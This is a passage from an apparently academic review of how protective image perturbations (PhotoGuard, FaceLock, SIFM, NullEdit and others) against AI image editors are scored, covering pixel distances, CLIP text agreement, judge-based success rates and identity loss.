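Distances still have advantages over a judged score. Anyone with the two pictures will always get the same PSNR, whereas an AI judge can change whenever its developer updates it. Calculating a distance takes very little computation compared with running the editor. Distances are also graded, which helps researchers tune a method. Gu and colleagues chose the number of random continuations for SPIN by comparing PSNR, LPIPS and running time, and a yes-or-no verdict could hide the small differences they were looking for.

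Pairing the edits by seed, as Wang and colleagues also do, rules out fresh noise as the cause of a difference, so the comparison shows whether the perturbation changed the editor's output. It does not show whether the change spoiled the edit, which is what the owner needs to know.

The two questions often have the same answer. Across all ten protections in the Stable Diffusion 3 results, the rank correlation between LPIPS and ISR is 0.64. Without MIST it rises to 0.97, so the two scores put the other nine methods in almost the same order. If a researcher only wants to know whether a new method is much stronger than an old one, LPIPS will usually give the right answer. But the researcher couldn't tell from the distances alone that MIST is the exception. ISR also relies on AI judges that can be wrong, and their errors may explain part of the disagreement.

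Many protections, including SPIN, also compute the perturbation by maximising a distance from the clean edit or a similar quantity. When the score is nearly the same as this objective, a good score mostly shows that the optimisation worked.

### Would a better distance help?

Wang and colleagues recommend replacing PSNR and SSIM with LPIPS. PSNR and SSIM rely on pixel statistics, whereas LPIPS compares how a network trained on images responds to each picture, which should be closer to what a person notices. They believe this can reduce the problems of relying on one reference picture. For example, moving a hat a few pixels to the left should change LPIPS much less than PSNR.

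Dong and colleagues reject LPIPS for the same reason they reject PSNR. Both measure the output's distance from one particular clean edit, although other edits can also be valid. A pointed hat and heavy make-up differ in content, so a measure that responds to content will give a large distance between them. Their witch example supports this, since both outputs had a high LPIPS. Wang and colleagues give no LPIPS values for the two hat outputs, so they do not show that LPIPS would have ranked those correctly.

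There is also reason to be careful about their recommendation, because their own protection, FaceLock, maximises the kind of difference that LPIPS measures, in this case between the network responses to the original photo and to the photo after it has passed through the editor's encoder and decoder. This gave FaceLock an advantage on LPIPS, where it had the highest score in their comparison, 0.436. PhotoGuard's encoder version was best on PSNR. Neither result settles which measure is right.

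Averaging over seeds does not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues average over five seeds and Lee and colleagues over ten, which makes the averages more stable. But if each protected edit is compared with one clean edit, a green hat still counts as a successful protection whenever the clean hat is blue.

A more promising repair, which none of these papers tests, is to compare the protected edit with many clean edits at once and to judge the distance by how much the clean edits differ among themselves. It could work like this:

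1. Edit the unprotected photo with 20 different seeds.
2. Edit the protected photo once, with a new seed.
3. For each of the 21 pictures, find the distance to the most similar of the other 20.
4. Count the protected edit as unusual only if this distance is larger for it than for any of the clean edits.

For clean edits y₁ to y₂₀ and protected edit p, the smallest distance is d(p) = min_j D(p, y_j), where D can be LPIPS or any other distance. If the perturbation has no effect, the protected edit is one more random output of the editor, so the chance that it has the largest nearest-neighbour distance of the 21 edits is at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. A protected edit with a green hat would pass as ordinary if one or two of the clean edits also had green hats. The clean edits also provide a floor for the test, because their variation shows how far apart two outputs can be without any perturbation.

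This test takes more computation. The benchmark of Gu and colleagues contains 3,000 image-instruction pairs, so 20 clean edits for each would mean 60,000 edits, though researchers could reuse them for every protection they test on the same editor. The test also can't pair edits by seed, because the protected edit has to be a fresh draw, so it will miss small effects that a paired comparison would catch.

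A bigger limit is that varying the seed does not produce every valid edit. An editor might always respond to "make her a witch" by adding a pointed hat, and never produce a witch with a broomstick and no hat. A perturbation that shifted it towards the broomstick would then look like a success, although the attacker still gets a witch. Editors also fail on unprotected photos, so some of the 20 clean edits may be failures, and a ruined protected edit that resembles one of them would count as ordinary. Removing the failed clean edits first would require a judge. The test measures whether an output is unusual for this editor, which is a better indication of whether the attack failed than distance from a single picture, but still an imperfect one.

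### Agreement with the text

The second way to score without a judge compares the output with the request, without using the clean edit. It usually relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a very large number of captioned pictures. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a picture and a fitting caption get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between the two embeddings measures how well the picture and text match. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

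Wang and colleagues use two versions. Write E for a CLIP embedding.

- CLIP-SD = cos(E_edit, E_desc) compares the edited picture with a description of the desired result, such as "a person with pink hair".
- CLIP-S = cos(E_edit − E_src, E_prompt) compares the change from the original photo to the edited picture with the instruction, such as "Turn the person's hair pink".

A lower score on either should mean better protection, because the output agrees less with what the attacker asked for. Neither uses a reference edit, so a green hat and a blue hat are equally good answers to "wear a hat". In principle, this removes the error in the hat example.

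In practice, the scores are a poor guide to edit quality. Wang and colleagues show three edits for the pink-hair instruction, with CLIP-S values of 0.091, 0.103 and 0.118, and rank them by eye in the opposite order. The lowest-scoring edit changes the hair and keeps the face, while the other two have stronger pink hair but alter the person. CLIP-S rises when an edit contains more of what the instruction mentions, whether or not the rest of the photo is preserved. The edit most useful to an attacker therefore gets the lowest score, which makes it look to the photo's owner like the best protected of the three.

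CLIP-S also varies too little between protections to be much use for choosing between them. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, edits of unprotected photos averaged 0.118, with a standard deviation of 0.037. The averages for six protections all lay between 0.108 and 0.116, so even the largest improvement was less than a third of that standard deviation. FaceLock and the VAE attack tied at 0.114, although their outputs differed from the clean edits by very different amounts (an LPIPS of 0.436 for FaceLock and 0.251 for the VAE attack).

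Part of the difficulty is that a cosine depends only on the direction of the change, not its size. If the editor hardly alters the photo, the difference E_edit − E_src is small, and incidental changes determine its direction. The score for an almost untouched photo is therefore close to arbitrary, even though the attacker has gained nothing.

The other version, CLIP-SD, contradicts CLIP-S. The average was 0.272 without protection, and five of the six protections raised it to between 0.277 and 0.284. Only the VAE attack lowered it, to 0.270. Taken at face value, these scores mean that five protections helped the attacker, whereas by CLIP-S, on the same kind of edits, all six helped the owner slightly. Both sets of differences are small, and their sign depends on which formula the researcher picks.

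Dong and colleagues found another kind of error when they scored two pictures against a detailed description of a person wearing a crown. The original photo, without a crown, scored higher than a correct edit with one. They suspect that CLIP mostly measures whether a picture and a text are broadly related, so one small object makes little difference. Attackers often want this sort of specific change, and a protection that prevented it could score worse than one that did not.

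### Can a protection make edits follow the text more closely?

Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, found that edits of images protected with PhotoGuard often matched the attacker's text more closely than edits of the unprotected images did. This is alarming for owners because it suggests that protection can help the attacker.

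They took photos from Flickr8k, a collection of more than 8,000 captioned pictures, and protected them with PhotoGuard. The editor was again Stable Diffusion v1.5, so each request was a description rather than an instruction. They used a language model to rewrite the first caption of each photo in two ways, and checked the results by hand. A "close" caption changes a few words, so "A young girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin" becomes "A young boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house". A "far" caption describes something unrelated, such as two cats lounging on a couch. They then edited the original and protected versions of each photo with both captions and five fixed seeds.

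They measured agreement with two scores. One is a rescaled cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the picture and the caption. It is also called CLIP-S, but it works like the CLIP-SD of Wang and colleagues, because it compares the whole picture with a description. The other, PAC-S++, is a similar score that its developers trained further to match human judgements of captions. For each image they calculated

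percentage change = (score of the protected edit − score of the clean edit) / score of the clean edit

Average agreement rose after protection in all four combinations of score and caption. The table gives the share of images for which agreement stayed the same or rose.

| Rewritten caption | Share by CLIP-S | Share by PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 54.23% | 61.82% |
| Far from the original | 61.54% | 67.79% |

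A second experiment tested edits that changed the artistic style, such as to Cubism or Impressionism. For photos protected with PhotoGuard, agreement with the text stayed the same or rose for 77.54% of images by CLIP-S and 68.43% by PAC-S++. For paintings protected with MIST or with Glaze, a tool meant to stop models from copying an artist's style, the shares were between 54% and 57%.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to how diffusion models work. The editor removes noise step by step and fills noisy areas with new content guided by the text. A protective perturbation makes the photo's latent representation noisier at every step, so the text has more influence on the result. To test this explanation, they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with plain random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The average agreement rose again in all four combinations, so the effect does not depend on anything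 specific to PhotoGuard.

The study gives good reason to doubt that PhotoGuard reliably stops this editor from following a description. If PhotoGuard usually made the editor produce grey or meaningless pictures, agreement with the text would have fallen for most images, even by a crude score. But the percentages are easy to overinterpret because they count a tiny rise in agreement the same as a large one. If a protection made no difference, agreement would rise for about half of the images, and the 54% for close captions by CLIP-S is not far from that.

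A valid edit must also preserve the photo while changing it as requested, and neither CLIP-S nor PAC-S++ measures how much of the photo is left. If Tang and colleagues' explanation is right, more of it will disappear, since the output follows the text instead where the photo becomes noisy. For a far caption, an output that shows two perfect cats and nothing of the girl agrees very well with the text but is useless to an attacker who wanted to misuse her picture. PhotoGuard aims to break the link between the photo and the output, so agreement with the text can rise when the protection is working as intended.

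The figures from Wang and colleagues fit this reading. Agreement with the description rose for five of their six protections, as it did for Tang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also measured the CLIP similarity between each edit and the original photo. It was 0.808 without protection, and all six protections lowered it, to between 0.648 and 0.786. So the protected edits tended to match the words slightly better and the photo worse. Whether an attacker would be pleased with such a picture depends on what was lost, which these scores don't measure.

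The evidence also depends on how reliable the scores are. Stable Diffusion v1.5 encodes its text with CLIP, so the scorer and the editor may share some errors. An output could move closer to what CLIP associates with a caption without looking any more like the caption to a person. Tang and colleagues checked that the scores respond to artistic styles, but they used pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from text, so the check does not rule out a shared error. The study also used an older editor that takes descriptions, and editors that follow instructions may behave differently.

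### Learned scores for edits

Newer papers add scores from models trained for a related task. *Copying As Defense* (2026), which protects photos by getting the editor to copy them, reports PickScore beside a CLIP score for the direction of the change. PickScore comes from a model trained on people's choices between generated pictures, and here it measures how well the output fits a caption of the requested result. Like CLIP-SD, it has the weakness that it does not use the original photo.

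*VETO* (2026) uses EditReward, which takes the original photo, the edited picture and the instruction, and returns a single score for the quality of the edit. The score uses the original photo as the reference for both protected and unprotected edits. It doesn't compare the protected edit with the unprotected one, so a green hat can score as well as a blue one. *VETO* also reports the Edit Success Rate (ESR), the share of edits that an AI judge counts as successful for the attacker. EditReward shows how badly an edit has suffered, which a yes-or-no verdict hides. Against the editor FLUX.2, for instance, *VETO* lowered the EditReward score substantially even at small perturbation budgets.

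Averaging such a score over many edits doesn't show how many photos are protected. A protection that ruins half of the edits and leaves the other half perfect may get the same average reward as one that makes every edit mediocre. Owners whose photos fall in the perfect half have no protection, while in the mediocre case everyone might be safe, or nobody, depending on how poor an edit has to be before an attacker gives up on it.

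## Defining failure by meaning: the edit misses the instruction or is unusable

Distances and text-agreement scores both leave out what the attacker wants from the picture. In December 2025, Dong and colleagues proposed a definition of success that starts there. They assume that an attacker wants an output that carries out the instruction and looks good enough to use. If either is missing, the edit is neutralised. This can happen in two ways:

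- Semantic mismatch: the output does not match the meaning of the instruction, so the attacker does not get the change they asked for.
- Perceptual degradation: the output has artifacts, distortion or noise bad enough to make it unacceptable or clearly manipulated. This damage must go beyond any visual change that the instruction itself requires.

An output with both problems also counts as a failure. The definition doesn't use the clean edit, so a judge needs only the original photo, the protected edit and the instruction. By this test, neither PhotoGuard nor Semantic Attack neutralised the edit in the witch example, however far their outputs were from the clean edit.

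### Testing for a property

Dong and colleagues check whether the output shows what the instruction means and is of usable quality. Nobody can list V(x, c), the set of valid edits, but this check doesn't depend on the set's size. A person can usually tell whether a single picture shows a witch, even in a costume that nobody thought of beforehand.

For *EditAgent* (2026), five Photoshop professionals looked at sets of candidate edits for the same request and marked each one as usable if it completed the instruction acceptably, even if another was better. A request could therefore have several usable edits or none.

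*VETO* pairs each of its 300 test requests with a short description of the intended result, such as a tabby cat wearing a colourful birthday party hat. Different images can match the same description, but it can still exclude edits that follow the instruction. If the instruction is "make her a witch" and the description mentions a pointed hat, a strict judge might reject an edit that uses heavy make-up instead.

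The older definition is still in use. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a general formula for protection, F(g(x̃)) ≠ y, where x̃ is the protected photo, g is whatever the attacker does to it first, F is the unwanted system and y is the output that the system is built to obtain. If y is one particular picture, almost any new seed satisfies the formula. In their chapter on generative models, however, they write that a protection succeeds if the system can no longer produce its intended edit. This condition concerns meaning, and it is stricter than a test of one output because it covers every attempt.

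Dong and colleagues' test is also weaker than membership of V(x, c), because neither of their conditions requires the rest of the photo to stay the same. If the street behind the witch becomes a forest, the output is not a valid edit, but it does not count as neutralised, because the editor carried out the instruction and the picture is clean. Treating such an edit as not neutralised is the cautious choice for an owner, because an attacker who wanted a witch would probably be satisfied. It is less clear how to classify the output if the editor replaces the woman with someone else.

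### One failure is enough

The attacker needs the output to carry out the instruction and to have no serious damage beyond what the instruction requires, so the owner needs only one of these conditions to fail.

Either failure is enough for the protection to succeed. A sharp photo with no witch in it is useless to someone who wanted a witch, and so is a photo in which the witch is unrecognizable because of noise.

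Dong and colleagues turn these verdicts into the Immunization Success Rate (ISR). For protected edit i, let mᵢ be 1 if the output shows semantic mismatch and 0 if not, and let dᵢ be the same for perceptual degradation. Over N edits,

ISR = (1/N) Σ max(mᵢ, dᵢ)

The maximum is 1 if the edit misses the instruction or is unusable. Two AI judges assess each output, which counts as a failed edit only if both find a failure.

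Suppose a researcher protects ten photos, edits each one and sorts the outputs like this:

| | Usable quality | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction carried out | 4 | 2 |
| Instruction missed | 3 | 1 |

Six of the ten edits fail in at least one way, so the ISR is 60%. The mismatch rate is 40% and the degradation rate is 30%. These add up to 70%, not 60%, because one output has both failures and is counted twice. The attacker got what they wanted in the other four cases.

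The Edit Success Rate in *VETO* counts an edit as successful only if it meets four conditions. The edit must make the requested change correctly, make no other important changes, preserve the identity of people and objects unless the instruction says otherwise, and introduce no major defects that the instruction did not ask for. Each added condition gives an edit another way to fail, and so gives the protection another way to count as successful. If one of the four successful edits above had also turned the street into a forest, the Edit Success Rate would be 30%, which would suggest that 70% of the photos were safe, while the ISR would still be 60%. Subtracting the Edit Success Rate from 100% therefore does not always give the ISR, even with a perfect judge.

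*Copying As Defense* uses a narrower definition, in which a protection succeeds when the edit fails to make the requested change to the subject of the photo, regardless of image quality. If an edit turned a woman into a witch as requested, the protection would have failed even if the image were covered in artifacts, as long as the witch was still the woman in the photo.

### Why weak editors get high scores

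An "or" rule counts both kinds of failure, including failures the protection didn't cause. Suppose an editor misses the instruction in 30% of ordinary edits and independently damages the picture in 20%. Then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% of edits fail in at least one way without any protection, so a perturbation that does nothing would have an ISR of 44%.

A perturbation that spoils half of the edits that would otherwise have worked would produce a failure rate of 44% + 28% = 72%. On a better editor, which misses 5% of instructions and damages 5% of pictures, the rate with the same perturbation would be only about 55%. The protection is equally good in both cases, but the failure rates differ by about 17 points.

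Editors often fail in this way. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) tested ten editors on unprotected images. With the AI model Qwen3-VL-8B as judge, InstructPix2Pix scored 24 out of 100 for removing objects and 52 for changing colours. HQ-Edit, another early editor, scored 27 and 28. The more recent Qwen-Image scored 76 and 78.

Dong and colleagues tested protections on InstructPix2Pix, HQ-Edit and Stable Diffusion 3. All eight protections had an ISR between 84% and 97% on HQ-Edit, while the five they could run on Stable Diffusion 3 had an ISR between 50% and 79%. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern, with ISRs of 77% to 94% on InstructPix2Pix and 56% to 90% on Stable Diffusion 3.

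The older editors may be easier to disrupt, which could explain part of the difference. But neither group reports an ISR for unprotected photos, so nobody can tell how much of each figure comes from the editor's own failures. Those failures may not explain everything. When Dong and colleagues tried new instructions on HQ-Edit, the weakest protection scored 45%, so the editor probably failed on its own in no more than 45% of those edits.

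Newer editors fail less often on unprotected images, but they still fail. In *VETO*'s tests, an AI judge accepted 49% to 83% of edits of unprotected images, depending on the editor and the kind of request, so 17% to 51% failed its four conditions. *Copying As Defense* reports an average of 81.4% for such edits.

The definition should still use "or", because the attacker needs an edit that both follows the instruction and is usable. With "and", a clean picture with no witch in it would count as a successful attack. The inflated score comes from not accounting for the editor's ordinary failures.

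### Two rates instead of one

A single ISR also does not show how the edits failed. Two protections could each have an ISR of 60%, one because the editor returns clean pictures that miss the instruction, and the other because it returns the requested change covered in artifacts. Unlike the clean pictures, the damaged ones still show the malicious content, so the owner is safe only if the judge was right that nobody would use or believe them.

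Human ratings in *VETO* show that visual artifacts can be separated from other failures. For each editing model, five people each rated 30 edits of photos protected with the method and marked every type of failure they saw. The ratings included a failure other than visual artifacts, such as a missing edit or a change of identity, in 95.3% of cases for FLUX.2 and 84.0% for FIBO-Edit. Even a reader who thinks artifacts shouldn't count would have to accept most of these protections as successful.

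Researchers who report an ISR already have the data to report mismatch and degradation separately. Gu and colleagues use AI judges that answer two questions about every output, one about mismatch and one about degradation, but the published results combine the answers. If one judge finds only a mismatch and the other finds only degradation, the output counts as neutralised even though the judges disagree on both questions.

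Reporting the mismatch rate, the degradation rate and their overlap would take only three numbers. It would also help readers interpret results from weak editors, since an editor that often ignores instructions will mostly raise the mismatch rate.

### Instructions that make the verdict difficult

A correct edit for "convert to watercolor" has soft edges, bleeding colours and less detail than the photo. The same features would be damage if the instruction asked for an ordinary photograph. Dong and colleagues therefore count only degradation beyond what the instruction requires, such as blocks of digital noise over the face in a watercolour.

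Many perturbations add faint textures to the output, and in a watercolour those can pass for brushwork or paper grain. The same protection may therefore have a lower ISR on requests to change an image's style than on requests for realistic edits. The lower score is fair because the attacker still gets a usable painting if the textures look like part of it.

"Make him a zombie" raises the same issue with content. The attacker wants torn skin and sunken eyes, but not a smeared background. Dong and colleagues show both kinds of failure for zombie requests. On Stable Diffusion 3, their protection left the picture too damaged to use. On HQ-Edit, a similar request about a woman produced a picture of a hallway, which is a clear mismatch.

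The wording of the exception matters. *VETO* excuses defects that the instruction "explicitly" requests, but "make him a zombie" does not explicitly request torn skin, although a sensible judge would accept it as part of the edit. Gu and colleagues include no exception and ask their judge only whether severe artifacts, noise or distortion make the picture unusable. The word "unusable" partly makes up for this, since a good zombie is usable for someone who wanted one. But a judge that takes the question literally could mark a correct watercolour or zombie as degraded, which would raise the ISR.

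A half-completed edit is harder to classify. Suppose an attacker types "put him in handcuffs next to a police car", and the output shows the handcuffs but no car. Dong and colleagues have no rule for this case, so the judge has to decide whether the picture matches the instruction's intent. The judge's prompt in *VETO* counts partial fulfilment as a failed edit. That is reasonable for grading editors, but it overstates a protection's success, because the handcuffs alone are enough to damage the man's reputation.

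Some researchers avoid the choice by grading edits. *MIEScore* (2026), which evaluates edits that combine several source images, rates instruction following from 0 to 5. Outputs with no edit or an irrelevant one get 0 to 1, those that partly deviate from the request get 3 to 4, and complete edits get 4 to 5. A success rate still needs a cutoff. If 30 of 100 edits to protected images score below 2, 25 score between 2 and 4, and 45 score above 4, the protection stopped 55% of the edits with a cutoff at 4 but only 30% with a cutoff at 2. The lower figure is safer for an image's owner to rely on, since a partial edit can do as much harm as a complete one.

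Vague instructions cause the opposite problem. Almost any clean picture satisfies "make it better", possibly including the original photo, so it is nearly impossible to show that an edit missed the instruction, and a protection can neutralise the edit only by degrading the picture. Editors also handle such requests unpredictably. In a few test cases in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025), the editor VAREdit made no visible change when asked to make a picture "look better", and it removed a cloud when asked to "make the sky louder". Judges might disagree about whether the unchanged picture is a failed edit, and neither verdict would be due to a protection.

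*VETO* leaves such requests out. Two of the researchers independently checked every pair of image and instruction and dropped any that either of them found ambiguous or impossible to evaluate, which left 300 of more than 1,000 candidates. The resulting rates apply only to clear requests, but this is probably a minor limitation, because someone who wants to harm a person in a photo usually has something specific in mind.

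### A protection built around the two conditions

Dong and colleagues also designed a protection, Synergistic Intermediate Feature Manipulation (SIFM), with one loss term for each kind of failure. It works on the features inside the denoiser. For image x, instruction c and step t, the program averages the outputs of M chosen layers:

φ_t(x, c) = (1/M) Σⱼ Lⱼ(z_t, c, t)

Here z_t is the noisy latent at step t, and Lⱼ is the output of layer j. The two loss terms are

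L_dist = Dist( φ_t(x + δ, c), φ_t(x, c) )

L_norm = ‖ φ_t(x + δ, c) ‖₁

L_dist is the distance, for example the mean squared difference, between the features of the protected photo and those of the original. Deeper layers of such networks carry much of an image's meaning, so Dong and colleagues expect that moving these features far enough will make the output fail to follow the instruction.

L_norm is the sum of the features' absolute values. Making it small pushes many of them to zero, which leaves the denoiser with a thinner description of the picture. Dong and colleagues expect the lost detail to grow into visible damage over the remaining steps. The program minimises

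L = L_norm − λ · L_dist

averaged over the chosen steps. The minus sign means that the distance grows while the features shrink, and λ sets the balance between the two. The program takes 100 steps within a budget of 0.03 of the pixel range, just under 8/255.

The norm term also gets the optimisation moving from its starting point, δ = 0, where a squared distance alone may have no gradient.

On Stable Diffusion 3, with 100 images and the instructions used to compute the perturbations, SIFM had an ISR of 79%, followed by Semantic Attack (70%), PhotoGuard's diffusion version (67%), its encoder version (63%) and EditShield (50%). The standard error of SIFM's nine-point lead is about six points, so this test alone does not prove much about whether SIFM is better than Semantic Attack. The later test by Gu and colleagues, with 500 images on the same editor, is more convincing because SIFM was 14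 points ahead of Semantic Attack.

To find out what each term contributes, Dong and colleagues ran SIFM with only one of them at a time:

| Loss | PSNR against the clean edit (lower = further away) | LPIPS against the clean edit (higher = further away) | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_dist only | 18.20 | 0.4394 | 66% |
| L_norm only | 16.41 | 0.4916 | 73% |
| Both | 15.79 | 0.5046 | 79% |

The combination did best, at 79%. With 100 images, the gap between 66% and 79% is larger than chance would usually produce, so the evidence that adding L_norm helps is fairly good. The evidence for adding L_dist is weak, because the gap between 73% and 79% is within chance.

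The table also cannot confirm the reasoning behind the design. L_dist is supposed to cause mismatch and L_norm degradation, but the ISR counts both together. Perhaps L_norm causes most of both. Separate mismatch and degradation rates for the three rows would have shown which loss causes which failure.

The choice of λ adds to the doubt. Dong and colleagues tried seven values from 0.001 to 1,000. The ISR was 79% at λ = 0.1 and between 70% and 76% at the others, while the PSNR stayed within 0.1 decibels. If a millionfold change in λ hardly alters the outputs by any other measure, the peak at 0.1 may be mostly luck. The main result uses this best setting, so its 79% is probably a little too high.

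### The clean edit in the training loss

Dong and colleagues removed the clean edit from the definition of success, but the loss still depends on it. L_dist measures how far the features have moved from φ_t(x, c), the features the denoiser computes from the unprotected photo under the same instruction. Those features are an early stage of the clean edit. Only a move towards a hallway helps the owner, but L_dist can grow just as much when the features move towards a pointed hat.

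It is reasonable to optimise a loss that differs from the measure of success, because a yes-or-no verdict from an AI judge doesn't change smoothly with the pixels, as gradient ascent requires. The loss can be a rough stand-in for the goal as long as the researchers then measure the goal itself. Separating the two is even an improvement, because SIFM could have failed on the ISR however well the optimisation went.

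Distance losses can also do very well by this test. SPIN, whose loss is only a distance from a clean edit, had the highest ISR in the tests by Gu and colleagues. Most possible pictures do not show a witch, so moving the output far enough from the clean edit will usually make the edit invalid. A smaller change may leave a valid edit, because the editor is still following the instruction and can produce a different witch.

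An experiment in *Copying As Defense* shows how strongly the instruction can influence an edit. In editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext, each piece of the new picture splits its attention among the instruction, the original photo and the picture so far, in shares that add up to 1. When the researchers set the photo's share to 0 in the early layers, the editor still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction, but when they set it to 1, the editor reproduced the photo instead of editing it.

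Their protection uses this second effect. For each piece of the new picture, m is the share of attention that goes to the photo. The perturbation minimises the average of (1 − m)² over all pieces, a loss that uses neither a clean edit nor an instruction. It resembles a targeted perturbation on a classifier because it steers the editor towards one particular wrong answer, the unedited photo. That photo is not a valid edit for nearly any request that asks for a visible change.

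Averaged over the editors and benchmarks in the study, this lowered edit success from 81.4% to 24.0%. DeContext, an earlier protection that reduces attention to the photo, lowered it only to 43.0%. Someone who doesn't count an unchanged photo as a success for the owner would read these figures differently, but the comparison shows that a protection can aim for a failed edit without using a clean edit as its reference.

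## Disputed outcomes: lost identity, an unchanged image, a refusal and a crude but harmful fake

Researchers disagree about whether a protection has succeeded when the editing service returns the photo unchanged, makes the requested edit perfectly but shows a different person, refuses the request, or produces a fake too crude for anyone to believe. The Immunization Success Rate (ISR) classifies most of these cases one way, and other groups have built protections on the opposite view.

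### An edit of somebody else

Wang and colleagues say a valid edit needs both prompt fidelity (carrying out the instruction) and image integrity (keeping the rest of the photo, including the face). A protection has to break only one of them. Most earlier methods tried to break prompt fidelity, but Wang and colleagues consider this unreliable because a single perturbation would have to defeat every possible instruction. A valid edit keeps the face the same whatever the instruction, so their method, FaceLock, lets the edit go ahead and tries to make the person in the result unrecognisable.

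They measured this with a face-recognition network, which compares two faces by cosine similarity, as CLIP does with images and text. The score is close to 1 for the same face and much lower for strangers. They edited portraits with InstructPix2Pix and compared each edited face with the original, so a lower score means the edit preserved less of the person's identity. The perturbation budget was 0.02 of the pixel range, about 5/255.

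| Protection | All edits | Accessories and clothes | Facial features | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.896 |
| EditShield | 0.641 | 0.489 | 0.673 | 0.770 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 0.590 | 0.507 | 0.483 | 0.837 |
| FaceLock | 0.315 | 0.245 | 0.339 | 0.362 |

The background column matters most for defamation, since an attacker can harm someone just by placing them somewhere they never were. PhotoGuard barely changed the face in background edits, while FaceLock changed it about as much as in the other edits.

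These are averages, so a score of 0.315 does not mean that 31.5% of the faces stayed recognisable. A recognition system compares each photo's score with a cutoff, and the averages don't show how many photos fell below it. The gain is also fragile, because FaceLock's similarity rose from 0.308 to 0.709 when Wang and colleagues saved the protected photos as JPEG files at quality 60.

A recognition network's score can also differ from a human viewer's judgment. The people whose judgment matters to the owner, such as friends, colleagues and employers, don't use a recognition network. An early version of FaceLock lowered the face similarity of one photo from 0.972 to 0.273, but the edited picture still looked like the original person. Wang and colleagues then added a term that rewards differences between the two pictures' features in an image network. The score for the same photo fell to 0.093,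 and the face visibly changed. Averaged over their test photos, the extra term hardly altered the similarity (0.380 before, 0.377 after), though it raised LPIPS from 0.381 to 0.423. Judged by face similarity alone, the two versions would have been nearly equal.

### What the photo adds to the edit

*NullEdit* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with FaceLock, the editor may still produce the sexual or violent picture the attacker requested, only with a different face.

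A good reply to this follows from the threat model in *VETO*. No perturbation can stop an editor from generating a harmful picture from the prompt alone. The attacker could have made a picture of a stranger dressed as a witch without the photo. The protection can only deny the attacker what the photo contributes, and it has done that if the person is no longer recognizable in the edited image.

*VETO* applies the same idea to objects. One instruction in a public benchmark mentions a "tiramisu cake", so an editor that gets no usable information from the protected photo can still draw a tiramisu. A judge who only checks for a cake would count the edit as successful, even though the cake in the photo has disappeared.

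One of the four tests behind *VETO*'s Edit Success Rate concerns identity. Under the judge's instructions, an edit that shows the wrong person fails even if the requested attribute appears. The judge applies all four tests at once and returns a single yes or no.

Identity matters most when the editor builds a whole new scene around the subject, which *VETO* calls an open-frame edit. Most of the original photo is supposed to disappear, so a judge can't check whether the background is still there. Half of the 300 test requests are open-frame edits, and they can be much harder to stop. On the editor FIBO-Edit, with a budget of 8/255, 10% of edits within the original scene succeeded against the earlier protection DeContext, compared with 32% of open-frame edits.

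Identity loss doesn't protect the owner if something other than her face identifies her, such as a tattoo, a distinctive dress, a living room that friends know or a name in the caption. For intimate images, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act treats a person as identifiable by their face or likeness, or by another distinguishing characteristic such as a unique birthmark. An attacker could also use a second tool to paste the original face back onto the finished picture.

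### Scoring identity, compliance and quality separately

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield*, keep the questions apart. They study BAGEL, a model that both understands and generates images, and report three scores for the edited picture:

- Face similarity to the original photo.
- Compliance. A language model splits the instruction into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is holding a book, and BAGEL itself answers them by looking at the edited picture. The score is the percentage of "yes" answers.
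- Image quality, by a formula called BRISQUE that detects unnatural distortion without any reference picture.

They also measure how much the protected edits as a group differ from the clean edits.

The separate scores show that some protections remove the person's likeness without stopping the edit. One instruction asked for a smiling person holding a book with "BAGEL" on the cover. VeAttack, which disturbs only the part of the model used for image understanding, lowered face similarity from 0.48 to 0.29, while compliance stayed at 98.5%. This is partial protection by FaceLock's criterion but almost none by the ISR, since the attacker got the smile and the book.

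They also show how much of the face an editor loses even when the photo is unprotected. For unprotected photos, similarity was 0.68 when the instruction asked for a bouquet of flowers, but only 0.15 when it asked for an umbrella on a rainy street or a pose by the Eiffel Tower. VeAttack cut the umbrella score by two-thirds, to 0.05, but the editor had already lost most of the likeness without it. A low similarity score is therefore evidence of protection only when compared with the score for the same instruction on the unprotected photo. Some instructions also lower the score by covering the face with a mask or helmet.

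Tan and colleagues propose a method that produces failed edits under nearly any definition. On the book instruction, face similarity and compliance both fell to zero, and the images show severe artifacts or a person who doesn't resemble the original.

Averaging identity and compliance separately can make a protection look weaker than it is. Suppose that 50 of 100 protected edits lose the person but follow the instruction, while the other 50 keep the person but ignore the instruction. Identity and compliance each average 50%, which suggests a mediocre protection. Yet no edit gives the attacker the right person with the requested change, so *VETO*'s joint test would put edit success at 0%. Separate scores help explain how edits fail, but counting the failures requires judging identity and compliance together for each edit.

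### Leaving the photo unedited

Huang and colleagues argue that the right result is a "stealthy no-op", in which the editor returns a natural picture of the same person in the same scene, without the requested change. They reject visible corruption because it exposes the protection, and identity drift, where the output shows a different person, because it leaves the edit in place.

The best argument for counting an unchanged image as a success is that the attacker ends up with roughly the photo the owner had already published, which can't cause the harm the edit would have caused. The protection may also be harder to notice. An attacker who sees a face turned into noise knows that the photo carries a perturbation and may try to remove it, while one who gets the photo back unchanged may blame the editor. But Huang and colleagues did not test how attackers react, and someone who thinks the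 editor misunderstood will probably rephrase the request.

NullEdit relies on the two ways in which some recent editors use the photo. An encoder passes on its appearance, and a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, combines the photo with the instruction to guide the denoiser's changes. NullEdit aims to preserve the first path, so that the editor can still reproduce the photo, and to disrupt the second.

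Write h(x, p) for the vision-language model's internal representation of photo x and instruction p, and p₀ for an instruction that asks for no change. The perturbation δ minimises

L = Sim( h(x + δ, p), h(x, p) ) − λ · Sim( h(x + δ, p), h(x, p₀) )

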